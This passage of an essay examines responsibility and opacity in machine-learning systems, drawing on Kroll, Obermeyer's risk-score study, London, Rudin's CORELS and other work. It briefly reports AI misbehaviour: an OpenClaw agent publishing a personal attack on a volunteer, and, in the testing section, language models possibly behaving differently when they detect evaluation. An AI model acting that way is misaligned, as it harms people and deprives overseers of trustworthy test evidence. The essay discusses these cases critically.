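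Kroll is most critical of developers who apply a learning method to whatever data they have, without deciding what the result should capture. If nobody can then understand the system, he regards this as the controller's choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and he calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice. He also rejects the comparison of algorithmic harms to pollution, which treats them as side effects that nobody could have foreseen. He says that arguing this way about a system "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee how every treatment will turn out either, yet we punish those who fall below the standard of their profession. What a company can foresee also depends on whom it asks. Journalism scholars might have expected fake news on social media well before the programmers did.

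The laboratory that assembled the training examples can keep a list of the organisms in them, and a physician can read that list. Kroll could therefore reply to Matthias's worry that nobody can see what a network's training left out.

### A risk score that predicted the wrong thing

The best evidence for Kroll's position appeared a year after his paper. American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, but places are limited, so they use commercial software to decide who needs them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used programs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The industry estimated that such software scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

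Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White with the patients' actual health. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Healthcare Dive reported that, among patients whose scores automatically put them into the programme, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

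The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent on average $1,801 a year less on them. Even accurate predictions of cost therefore understated Black patients' need for care. Researchers could discover this by learning what the program predicted and comparing its scores with the patients' illnesses, without reading the model's weights.

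This also suggested a fix. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works, reports that the new target removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

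Later work suggests that a developer could now find the problem before releasing the product. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a statistic for comparing groups of patients in a dataset. When the researchers identified high-risk patients by total cost, the statistic differed between Black and White patients by 0.47. When they used active chronic conditions instead, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such a test may make a badly chosen target harder to excuse, as better debugging tools made bugs harder to excuse.

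The study needed unusual access, however. Obermeyer and colleagues say that outsiders "can only guess" why a disparity arises unless they have the algorithm's training data, its prediction method and its objective function, which is the quantity it is trained to optimize. Kroll could fairly answer that the obstacle here is commercial secrecy, which a government can remove. But he also says that information about design is "always available", when usually only the company that outsiders want to question has it.

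Blame is also harder to establish in this case than cause. Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry, and by some measures of accuracy cost looked like a good substitute for health. A doctor who does what competent colleagues do is usually safe from a malpractice charge. Kroll defines malpractice as a bad outcome that more responsible behaviour would have avoided, and he concedes that what counts as responsible enough is "almost entirely unexplored". It seems fair to expect the maker of a health program to check its scores against patients' health, since health systems already hold the records. But that would be a new standard, and the manufacturer could reply that it did not exist when the product was built.

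The study also did not explain any single score. A patient who asks why the program passed her over learns only that it underestimated the needs of people like her, though she may care more about having the program corrected than about getting a fuller answer. Kroll doubts the value of a right to individual explanations, partly because they can miss unfairness to a whole group. His view is harder to accept in the case of Sullivan's prisoner, who is owed reasons that concern him personally.

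### Blame for deploying and blame for the harm

Kroll's argument is about institutions, but philosophers have a more direct version about the person who deploys the system. As Vallor and Vierkant (2024) put the argument in *Find the Gap*, whoever deploys a "predictably unpredictable" system is responsible for the harm it causes. That person may have been unable to foresee the particular accident, but could have declined to use an unpredictable machine for the task.

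*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, supports this with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. The chapter holds her responsible because she knew that a seizure was possible and was free to weigh that risk before she chose to drive. It treats a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon in the same way. He can't know when or where it will kill a civilian, but he knows that it might. The chapter therefore rejects Matthias's premise that responsibility requires control over the outcome, and argues that it is enough to have freely taken a risk of a kind one knew about or should have known about.

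The example is persuasive partly because driving with a serious risk of seizures is reckless. Suppose instead that the driver has gone ten years without a seizure and her doctors have told her she may drive. She still knows there is some risk, but if she has a seizure and injures the cyclist, few people would blame her for the injury, because she did nothing wrong by driving. In the original case, she is to blame for the injury because she is to blame for deciding to drive.

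The same holds for learning systems. A commander who sends a barely tested weapon into a crowded town is to blame for the civilians it kills, because the danger to them made his decision reckless. A hospital that adopts a well-tested scanner with a published rate of false alarms is in much the same position as the programmer of Matthias's lung-cancer system, and need not be to blame for each false alarm. The chapter counts as responsible anyone who could rightly be punished, even if no punishment follows. Holding the hospital responsible for every false alarm would therefore make it a candidate for punishment each time, which can't be right.

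Blame may also be too small for the harm. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that our strong intuitions call for. If a commander is slightly careless in approving a weapon that then kills forty people, he is somewhat to blame, but many would feel that forty deaths call for more. The handbook chapter treats one responsible person as enough to refute the claim of a gap, but on Da Silva's definition that isn't enough. People faced this difficulty long before machine learning, though. A driver who glances at his phone and kills a child did nothing worse than one who glances and hits nobody, and philosophers still disagree about whether he deserves more blame.

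The chapter describes cases that only look like responsibility gaps. Someone who steps in chewing gum on the street will never find the person who dropped it, but that person exists and is to blame. The anonymous person who ran the OpenClaw agent is like the one who dropped the gum. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, the crew had left its doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to decide how responsible each one was. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many parties are responsible for the harm it causes.

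Some defenders of learning machines object that refusing to deploy any unpredictable machine would mean losing large benefits, including fewer accidents overall. But whoever deploys such a machine can cite those benefits to justify the decision. This objection matters less than the chapter's own concession that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, as perhaps with the robot dog that taught itself to gallop.

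### Denying the gap, or denying that it matters

Friedman observes in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* that philosophers who reject Matthias's conclusion do so in two main ways. Some deny that there are responsibility gaps, while others accept that there may be some but see little reason to worry.

Daniel Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the core of Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for a machine's behaviour to some person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of responsibility either, we were wrong to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

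Tigard can therefore accept everything Matthias says about learning machines and still reject the inference that something is missing because nobody meets the conditions for blame. This seems right for a man struck by lightning, whose family has no culprit to look for, but it is less convincing for a patient misdiagnosed by a commercial product. People designed, sold and profited from that product, and her feeling that one of them should answer for the result is not obviously mistaken. Tigard's dilemma depends on the assumption that such a feeling is mistaken whenever nobody is to blame.

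Tigard has a better argument, based on how people hold each other responsible in practice. We do this in many ways, and *Owning Decisions* notes that one of them, blaming or punishing people for misconduct, usually requires knowledge and control. Other ways require less. For example, neighbours expect the owner of a dog that bites to do something about it, even though nobody can predict the next bite. In a later article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he discusses demanding answers from others as a way of locating responsibility. He also thinks we can demand that a machine do better and correct it until it does.

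Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that responsibility cannot depend on knowledge and control alone. Experiments suggest that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed cues influence people's choices, and that people often make up reasons afterwards. Researchers dispute some of these results, but if a partial lack of knowledge and control were enough to abolish responsibility, very little human responsibility would be left. Vallor and Vierkant still think Tigard is too optimistic. In their view, holding people responsible works because it makes them more responsible over time, and this depends on each side being vulnerable to the other. A dog owner has to face his neighbours, whereas software feels nothing when someone blames it, and the employees behind it may never meet anyone it has harmed.

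Peter Königs is the best-known member of the other group. He allows that gaps may occur but says that "we need not be too concerned about them". He therefore rejects the value judgement in Matthias's argument that harm without a culprit is a serious threat to justice. The 2025 handbook chapter offers two reasons for this view. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent further harm, and if a hiring program ignores every letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Another purpose is to affirm the worth of the victim, which can also be done without blaming anyone, for example by holding a funeral.

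The Obermeyer case partly supports the point about prevention, because the manufacturer helped to correct its program even though no court had found it at fault. But it did so after outside researchers showed it evidence of a racial disparity, which they later published in *Science*. A company that expected neither blame nor bad publicity would have had less reason to cooperate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have the same worry about people who regularly escape blame. The comparison with a funeral is weak, because families whose relatives die in an accident hold a funeral and then often spend years trying to find out who let it happen.

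### Models without a single purpose

All these arguments are easiest to apply to a system with one job. The developer of a general-purpose language model releases it without choosing a single job for it. People may use it to translate a contract, write software or ask about a pain in the chest. Kroll tells us to ask why a developer judged its system fit for its purpose, but this developer may have had thousands of purposes in mind, or none in particular, and it can't test the model for every use.

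Kroll's two routes to understanding also yield less for language models. Obermeyer and colleagues could check each risk score against the patient's illnesses, but nobody keeps a similar record of what happened to everyone who asked a chatbot about chest pain. Knowing the training target also helps less. In the program Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the use of cost as the target explained the whole disparity between Black and White patients. A language model is trained to continue text, and then to give answers that human raters prefer. This may explain why it can be fluent and wrong, but it explains very little about why it gave one user the wrong dose of a medicine. A laboratory can list its organisms, but no developer can list everything that is missing from a large part of the internet.

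The best reply is that somebody still chooses a purpose later. When a hospital uses a general model to summarise its discharge notes, it can write down what a good summary must contain and test the model on several hundred old notes. If the hospital can't establish that the model is good enough, it should not use it, and on Kroll's view using it anyway is malpractice. A developer that releases a model for open-ended use also makes a judgement that others can examine. It can say which uses it expected, which of them it tested, what it prohibited and how it monitors for problems after release. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug for a condition it isn't approved to treat takes responsibility for that decision, while the manufacturer must still pay attention to reports of side effects.

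This works reasonably well for the hospital, although it divides the relevant knowledge between the hospital and the developer. The researchers who studied the risk score had its target, its outputs and the patients' records. But with a general model, the developer knows how it trained the model and the hospital knows its patients. If a summary leaves out an allergy, each may truthfully say it didn't know what the other knew. A duty to share information would weaken both excuses.

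It works less well for a person at home who asks a chatbot about her medicines. She chose the purpose, but she can't test the model and no professional has tested it for her. It would be unfair to treat her question as an informed judgement that the model was fit to answer it. The developer is much better placed to make that judgement, since it knows that many people ask such questions, even if it can't foresee hers.

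Agents that carry out long tasks are harder still, because whether anyone could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly we describe it. The developer of the language model behind the OpenClaw agent could surely have foreseen that an agent would one day publish something offensive. Whether the developer should have foreseen a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected a piece of code is much less clear. Using the broad description would make developers answer for nearly everything their models do, while using only the narrow one would bring back Matthias's responsibility gap. A standard of care would have to settle on something in between, and it would change with experience, since a developer could hardly call another such attack unforeseeable after February 2026.

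## The case for judging opaque systems by tested performance

Several philosophers hold that a good enough record can justify using a system that nobody can explain. They often argue from medicine, where doctors have always relied on treatments they did not understand. On this view, a hospital that has tested a model on several hundred old discharge notes and found the summaries good may not need to ask how the model produced them.

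### Medicine without mechanisms

Physicians prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that machine learning in medicine should have to pass careful testing, as such drugs do.

An engineer who designs a bridge can explain each decision, because engineers know most of what makes a bridge stand or fall. Doctors know much less about the causes of what they treat, and London thinks medical theories are often less trustworthy than trial results. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a cancerous breast, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Another trial, which gave beta-carotene and retinol to people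 at high risk of lung cancer, was stopped early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

Doctors' judgement is often no easier to inspect than an opaque program. Many patients are older or have more illnesses than the people in trials, so a doctor has to guess from experience whether a treatment will suit them. She may be unable to explain the guess, and an equally qualified colleague might guess differently. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to make such predictions and underestimate statistical methods. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque program diagnoses more accurately than a simple one, a hospital that picks the simple one for its clarity will miss some illnesses it could have caught.

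Under his demanding standard, regulators would approve a system for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific condition. Developers would test it on data from several settings, then compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking its accuracy afterwards.

The restriction to a named task matters in a well-known case, in which a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually send patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk. London answers that the prediction was correct for patients who would get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. This seems right, but someone first has to notice the difference between these uses, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it because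 the predictions are accurate.

Mishra defends a similar position in an Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the claim that accuracy usually requires opacity. Mishra replies that simple models depend on people's understanding of a disease, which is unlikely to grow as fast as the supply of data and computing power.

### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

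London's view fits reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Alvin Goldman, its best-known defender, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup from a bad machine is luck, but if a reliable machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too.

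Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to the computer simulations that Humphreys had called essentially opaque. On their account a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism and give four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with the world;
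- robustness analysis, which looks for results that several differently built models share;
- the record of earlier successes and failures with the same methods;
- the knowledge of experts.

One example of robustness is a comparison of two simulations of epidemics in Italy. One simulation represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into a grid of cells. If such different models agree, their shared result is less likely to be due to how either was built.

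Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek require more of scientists, who must be able to give reasons for trusting a verification method if someone challenges it. Those reasons may depend on other methods that also need support, and they admit that they can't say where the chain ends. This requirement is essential for accountability, because a hospital that had never checked its model would have nothing to tell a regulator, even if the model happened to be reliable.

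*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC, a common measure of performance, was 0.954. This means the network had a 95.4% chance of scoring a randomly chosen criminal higher than a randomly chosen non-criminal, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the original labels matched some pattern in the photographs.

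Durán still regards the network as unreliable. What counts as a crime depends on law and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects crime to the distance between a person's eyes. He therefore wants evidence of technical performance, a proper connection with scientific knowledge, and acceptance by a community that has debated and repeated the results. The labels are another reason for doubt, because they recorded whether someone had a conviction or was wanted by the police. Even a perfect score would show only that the network could predict convictions or wanted status. The health-care program that used cost as a stand-in for illness had the same defect.

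Durán does not say how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and he doubts that one answer would suit every case, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same system. He also thinks a system can be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which applies the theory to people working with AI, says reliability gives "defeasible" reasons to use an output, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. A doctor in Seoul who knew of Watson's American record had a reason to follow its recommendations, but lost much of that reason once the local results came in.

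### What a clean test can establish

Matthias dismissed success rates as an answer to who is responsible, but they do tell a hospital what risk it is taking. How much they tell it depends on the number of trials. Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure, and its true failure rate is p. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

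(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3 per cent. A system with that failure rate would still have about one chance in twenty of passing all 1,000. To support a bound of 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

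A hospital that checks 300 summaries and finds no serious errors can claim a serious error rate of at most 1 per cent. If it discharges 20,000 patients a year, up to 200 summaries could still be seriously wrong. This may be acceptable if a doctor reads each one, but 300 tests without a serious error would be a poor reason to let software set doses by itself.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred notes by the same two doctors are less informative than 300 notes by many doctors, because a system that handles one doctor's style correctly will probably do so every time. If the hospital then opens a children's ward, the formula will not account for the change, and the old result will provide very little evidence of how the system performs for the new patients.

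Small groups are a problem even when conditions stay the same. If 50 of the 1,000 patients in a clean test have kidney disease, the bound for that group is 3/50, or 6 per cent. To support a bound of 0.3 per cent separately for each of ten groups, the developer needs 1,000 patients from every group.

Random trials are also a weak guide to how a system performs when someone is looking for a failure. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. A fraudster needs only one such picture, even if none would turn up in a million ordinary photographs.

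The inference from test results to ordinary use fails if a system can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over. People designed that software to cheat, but a language model might learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, since test questions often look unlike real requests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it seemed to be in one. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, repeating the test 300,000 times adds no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. The tester has to make the trials indistinguishable from ordinary use, or measure ordinary use itself.

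### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that predicted sepsis from these records, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's records and reported the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

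Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent. It still produced alerts for 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7 per cent of the sepsis cases.

Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC from 0.63, because the AUC takes every threshold into account. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent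 on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The last change reduced a weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

The case supports London in one respect, since the Michigan researchers exposed the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes, without needing to explain any single score. But a standard of tested performance protects patients only if someone has a duty to do the testing, and hospitals had adopted this model before anyone published such a comparison on this scale. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses the case as an example of an "accountability vacuum", in which organisations have not clearly assigned, or do not carry out, the work of validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system.

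### Who decides what is good enough

A hospital that lowers the threshold for sepsis alerts will catch more cases and interrupt its nurses more often. Testing cannot determine whether the extra detections are worth the interruptions. David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposed that the public should settle such questions and stop demanding reasons for individual decisions. He thinks that simplifying a model until people can understand it removes the complexity that made it useful, Quartz reported. Citizens and regulators can instead decide what a system should optimise and what they are willing to give up for it. For example, they can debate whether self-driving cars should favour speed or safety without knowing anything about neural networks.

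Letting the public set performance goals has democratic appeal, because experts and companies now make most of these choices in private. It also gives regulators something to enforce, but they would have to do so with tests, and some goals are very hard to test. If the public demanded that self-driving cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive its cars about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that they met this limit before they went on sale. In practice, regulators would have to allow the cars on the road with weaker evidence and monitor the results.

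Public goals also concern overall results, so a parole system could meet all of them and still fail Sullivan's prisoner. Weinberger has since argued that inexplicability is a feature of the universe, which he calls "the ultimate black box". He may be right, but the prisoner objects to a decision that officials made and could have made in another way.

### People are opaque too

Judges, recruiters and doctors also make decisions that nobody can trace, and they may think of their reasons only afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. When we ask someone to justify a decision, we want to hear about her aims and beliefs rather than her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of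 explanation the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think we should prefer it for automated decisions too, over explanations of a system's internal architecture.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI can be as transparent as people, this does not make it equally acceptable. People are opaque in much the same way as one another, and we have lived with their opacity for a very long time. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. An opaque program may therefore discriminate in ways that no prejudiced person would think of and that nobody knows to look for.

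A driving test lasts less than an hour, so by the 3/n calculation the examiner should learn almost nothing from it about rare accidents. We accept it because we already know a great deal about people. A learner who brakes for a child will also brake for a child dressed as a ghost, and no examiner needs to check. The doctored photograph of a cat shows the danger of making such assumptions about a neural network, so its developer has to test much of what we can take for granted in a person. Hill is too generous, though, when he calls human decision-making safe, since people have done terrible things for reasons they could not or would not explain. Their failings are at least familiar, and societies have developed appeals, juries and second opinions to guard against them.

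People can also explain their decisions when asked. A judge's stated reasons may not describe how she reached her decision, but she can be held to them. If she says she refused bail because the defendant had missed two hearings, his lawyer can show that he missed only one, and the next defendant with two missed hearings can expect the same treatment. A program can print a reason too, but nobody is committed to that reason unless the developers have tied the program's later outputs to it.

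Sanctions are a third difference. A surgeon who might lose her licence has a motive to take care in situations that no examiner foresaw. Software has no such motive, although the company that sells it does. Zerilli and colleagues compare compulsory software updates to the continuing education that many professions require. Updates have the advantage that a developer can correct every copy at once, while each doctor has to learn separately. But until the correction, every copy has the same fault, so a prejudiced program can harm people in every court that uses it, rather than just those who come before one prejudiced judge.

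### Trusting an expert

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks opaque systems should be compared with specialists rather than with ordinary human decisions. Most people cannot follow the reasoning behind a hurricane forecast, yet they are sensible to evacuate because of it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that deferring to an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself, if one has not done the inquiry, is not competent to do it and could not assess the evidence.

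Ross would allow opaque AI where it could do serious harm only if neither people nor understandable models have done the task on the required scale, no understandable model could practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. She accepts that many systems already in use would probably fail the first condition. Even when a system meets all three, she requires that its expected benefits outweigh the harm from failure and from leaving the task undone, and that people stay involved to weigh competing values and watch for bias.

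Patients trust doctors largely because medical schools and licensing boards have checked them and the boards can revoke their licenses. Ross hopes that certifying bodies could do something similar for AI, but she admits that society learned which human credentials to trust over a long history that AI lacks. She tentatively suggests replacing that history with the number of epochs, or complete passes through the training data, that a model has undergone. This is a poor substitute, because a long record is valuable for showing how someone handles unexpected situations, and repeating the same data doesn't show that.

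A more promising suggestion is to build several models independently and check whether they agree, much as a patient might get a second opinion. Ross wants the models to have different designs and different training data, because models trained on the same records may make the same mistake.

A larger flaw in the comparison is that a cardiologist's reasoning is obscure to her patient but not to other cardiologists, who can read her notes and tell her if she has misread a scan. Müller calls this shallow opacity. The boards that certify doctors are made up of people who understand the work. A board that certified a deep neural network could examine its results and its developers' methods, but it might understand the network's reasoning no better than the patient understands the cardiologist's, so the certification would be only as reliable as the tests behind it.

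### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain sees a danger in having very many opaque systems, even if each has passed its tests. When we discover that something works without learning why, we take on what he calls "intellectual debt". We get the benefit immediately and expect to find the explanation later. This can be well worth doing, but he thinks machine learning is encouraging people to do it in almost every field at the same time.

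A theory also lets its users work out when to stop relying on it. For example, a doctor who believes that a drug works by blocking a certain enzyme has reason to worry about giving it to a patient who lacks that enzyme. A record of correct results provides no such warning, and if a model's users have dismissed the people who used to do the job, nobody may be left to notice when the model starts to go wrong.

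Automated systems that work well separately can cause problems when they interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that two booksellers on Amazon were asking more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million for an ordinary used book about flies. One seller always set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other always set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Either rule would have been sensible by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent in every round. The rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices. Two neural networks would have been much harder to work out, and testing either one alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

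The usual reply is that medicine has for generations used treatments without knowing how they work. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown according to its leaflet, and few patients would be better off if regulators had banned it for that reason. Zittrain agrees that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. A drug that already works can also lead to knowledge, because researchers know what to look for. According to Zittrain, researchers explained how aspirin works only in the 1990s, and the explanation gave them leads for better painkillers.

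The comparison with medicine is a good reply to anyone who would forbid unexplained systems altogether, but it depends on how medicine controls the risks of treatments it cannot explain. An aspirin tablet is the same substance in every hospital and does not change after approval, so evidence about it accumulates for decades. A developer may replace a model within months, and much of the evidence about the old version then no longer applies. Drugs also interact, and doctors often discover this only after patients have been harmed. With 10 drugs there are 45 pairs to check, and with 100 there are 4,950. Zittrain therefore proposes that universities keep copies of widely used machine-learning models and their data, so that researchers can see where society depends on unexplained answers and decide which ones most urgently need an explanation.

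## The case for requiring understandable models and reasons

Zittrain assumes that society will go on relying on answers it cannot explain, and he wants to know where it does so. Other writers think that some decisions should not depend on such answers. They make two demands that are easy to confuse. The first is that organisations making high-stakes decisions use an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. The second is that these organisations give reasons to the people their decisions affect. A bank could use an interpretable model and still tell its applicants nothing, or it could refuse a loan because of a neural network's score and give the applicant reasons afterwards.

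### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people assume good predictions need a black box without checking whether a simpler model would do as well. Her main example is COMPAS, and she was one of the researchers who built a rival to it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe a program called CORELS that searches past cases for a short list of if-then rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this list:

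- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict a new charge within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

That is the whole model, whereas COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, including how often the person has moved house in the past year and whether a parent ever went to prison.

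Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on 6,907 people who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They trained CORELS on nine tenths of the records and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. The lists it produced were much the same each time and were right in 66.5 per cent of cases on average. COMPAS was right in 66.0 per cent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Both figures varied by about two points between tests, so the difference is negligible. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right in about 54 per cent of cases.

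The comparison with COMPAS somewhat favored CORELS, which had learned from the same county's records. But Angelino and colleagues also gave those records to several methods that produce opaque models, such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these methods and CORELS. This second comparison matters more to the case against opacity, because Rudin rejects Sullivan's description of COMPAS as a product of machine learning. She thinks experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could read it if its maker published it. If so, matching its accuracy is an argument against secrecy rather than opacity.

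CORELS looks for the list that makes this quantity as small as possible:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each extra rule. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005, so adding a rule was worthwhile only if it corrected at least half a per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people. Older methods add one rule at a time and don't reconsider, so when they produce a poor list, nobody knows whether a better one exists. CORELS rules out whole groups of lists that cannot beat the best one found, until it has proved that no other list scores better on the training data. The proof covers only lists made from the conditions that the researchers supplied. Still, when a vendor claims that no short list of rules could do the job, others can now test that claim by searching for one.

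The three rules wrongly flag black defendants more often than white ones, as ProPublica found COMPAS did. But a reader can see a likely explanation, since the rules count prior offences, and black defendants in the data had 4.4 on average against 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should rely on those counts, which may partly reflect how the police work. A nineteen-year-old man with no record can also see that the rules class him as a likely offender because of his age and sex, and he may fairly think that a terrible reason.

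A short list is also easier to apply correctly. If a clerk enters each of 130 answers wrongly one time in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain a mistake. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, though Rudin suspects many of them don't know this. Anyone can see what a list of three rules leaves out, whereas Matthias complained that nobody can see what information is missing from a neural network.

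### What a readable model revealed about asthma

London defended the neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, but how researchers noticed the problem is a good argument for readable models. According to Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the opaque model did very well in validation tests. The researchers had also trained a less accurate but readable model on the same records. When they read it, they saw that it treated asthma as a reason to expect a good outcome. The doctors on the project knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they realised that intensive care had produced the good outcomes.

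The team could have anticipated this but did not. Once they knew about the asthma mistake, they could have tested the opaque model for it. They were more worried that the opaque model, which fitted the data more closely than the readable one, might have learned other dangerous patterns that they had no reason to test for.

The case also shows why a better test score does not always mean a better model. If the doctors had corrected the readable model so that asthma raised the predicted risk, the model would have been safer to use. But it would have done worse on the hospital's records, in which patients with asthma usually survived. Fazelpour (2024) notes more generally in *Disciplining deliberation* that developers measure accuracy against a recorded outcome that stands in for what people care about. If the stand-in is poor, a model with somewhat lower measured accuracy can lead to better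 decisions.

But reading a model helps only if the reader knows enough to spot a suspect rule. The doctors saw that the asthma rule was absurd because they understood asthma. They might have accepted an equally dangerous rule about an obscure blood test.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin has a theoretical reason for expecting simple models to do well. Let L(h) be the error of a model h, and let h* be the best model available. The models that are nearly as good are those for which

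L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

where ε is some small loss that nobody would mind. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If the data are limited, a great many models may belong to it, and the more varied they are, the likelier it is that at least one is simple. Requiring an interpretable model costs more than ε only if the set contains none. This is an argument about what is likely, and Fazelpour draws the cautious conclusion from it, which is that nobody should assume in advance that there will be a cost.

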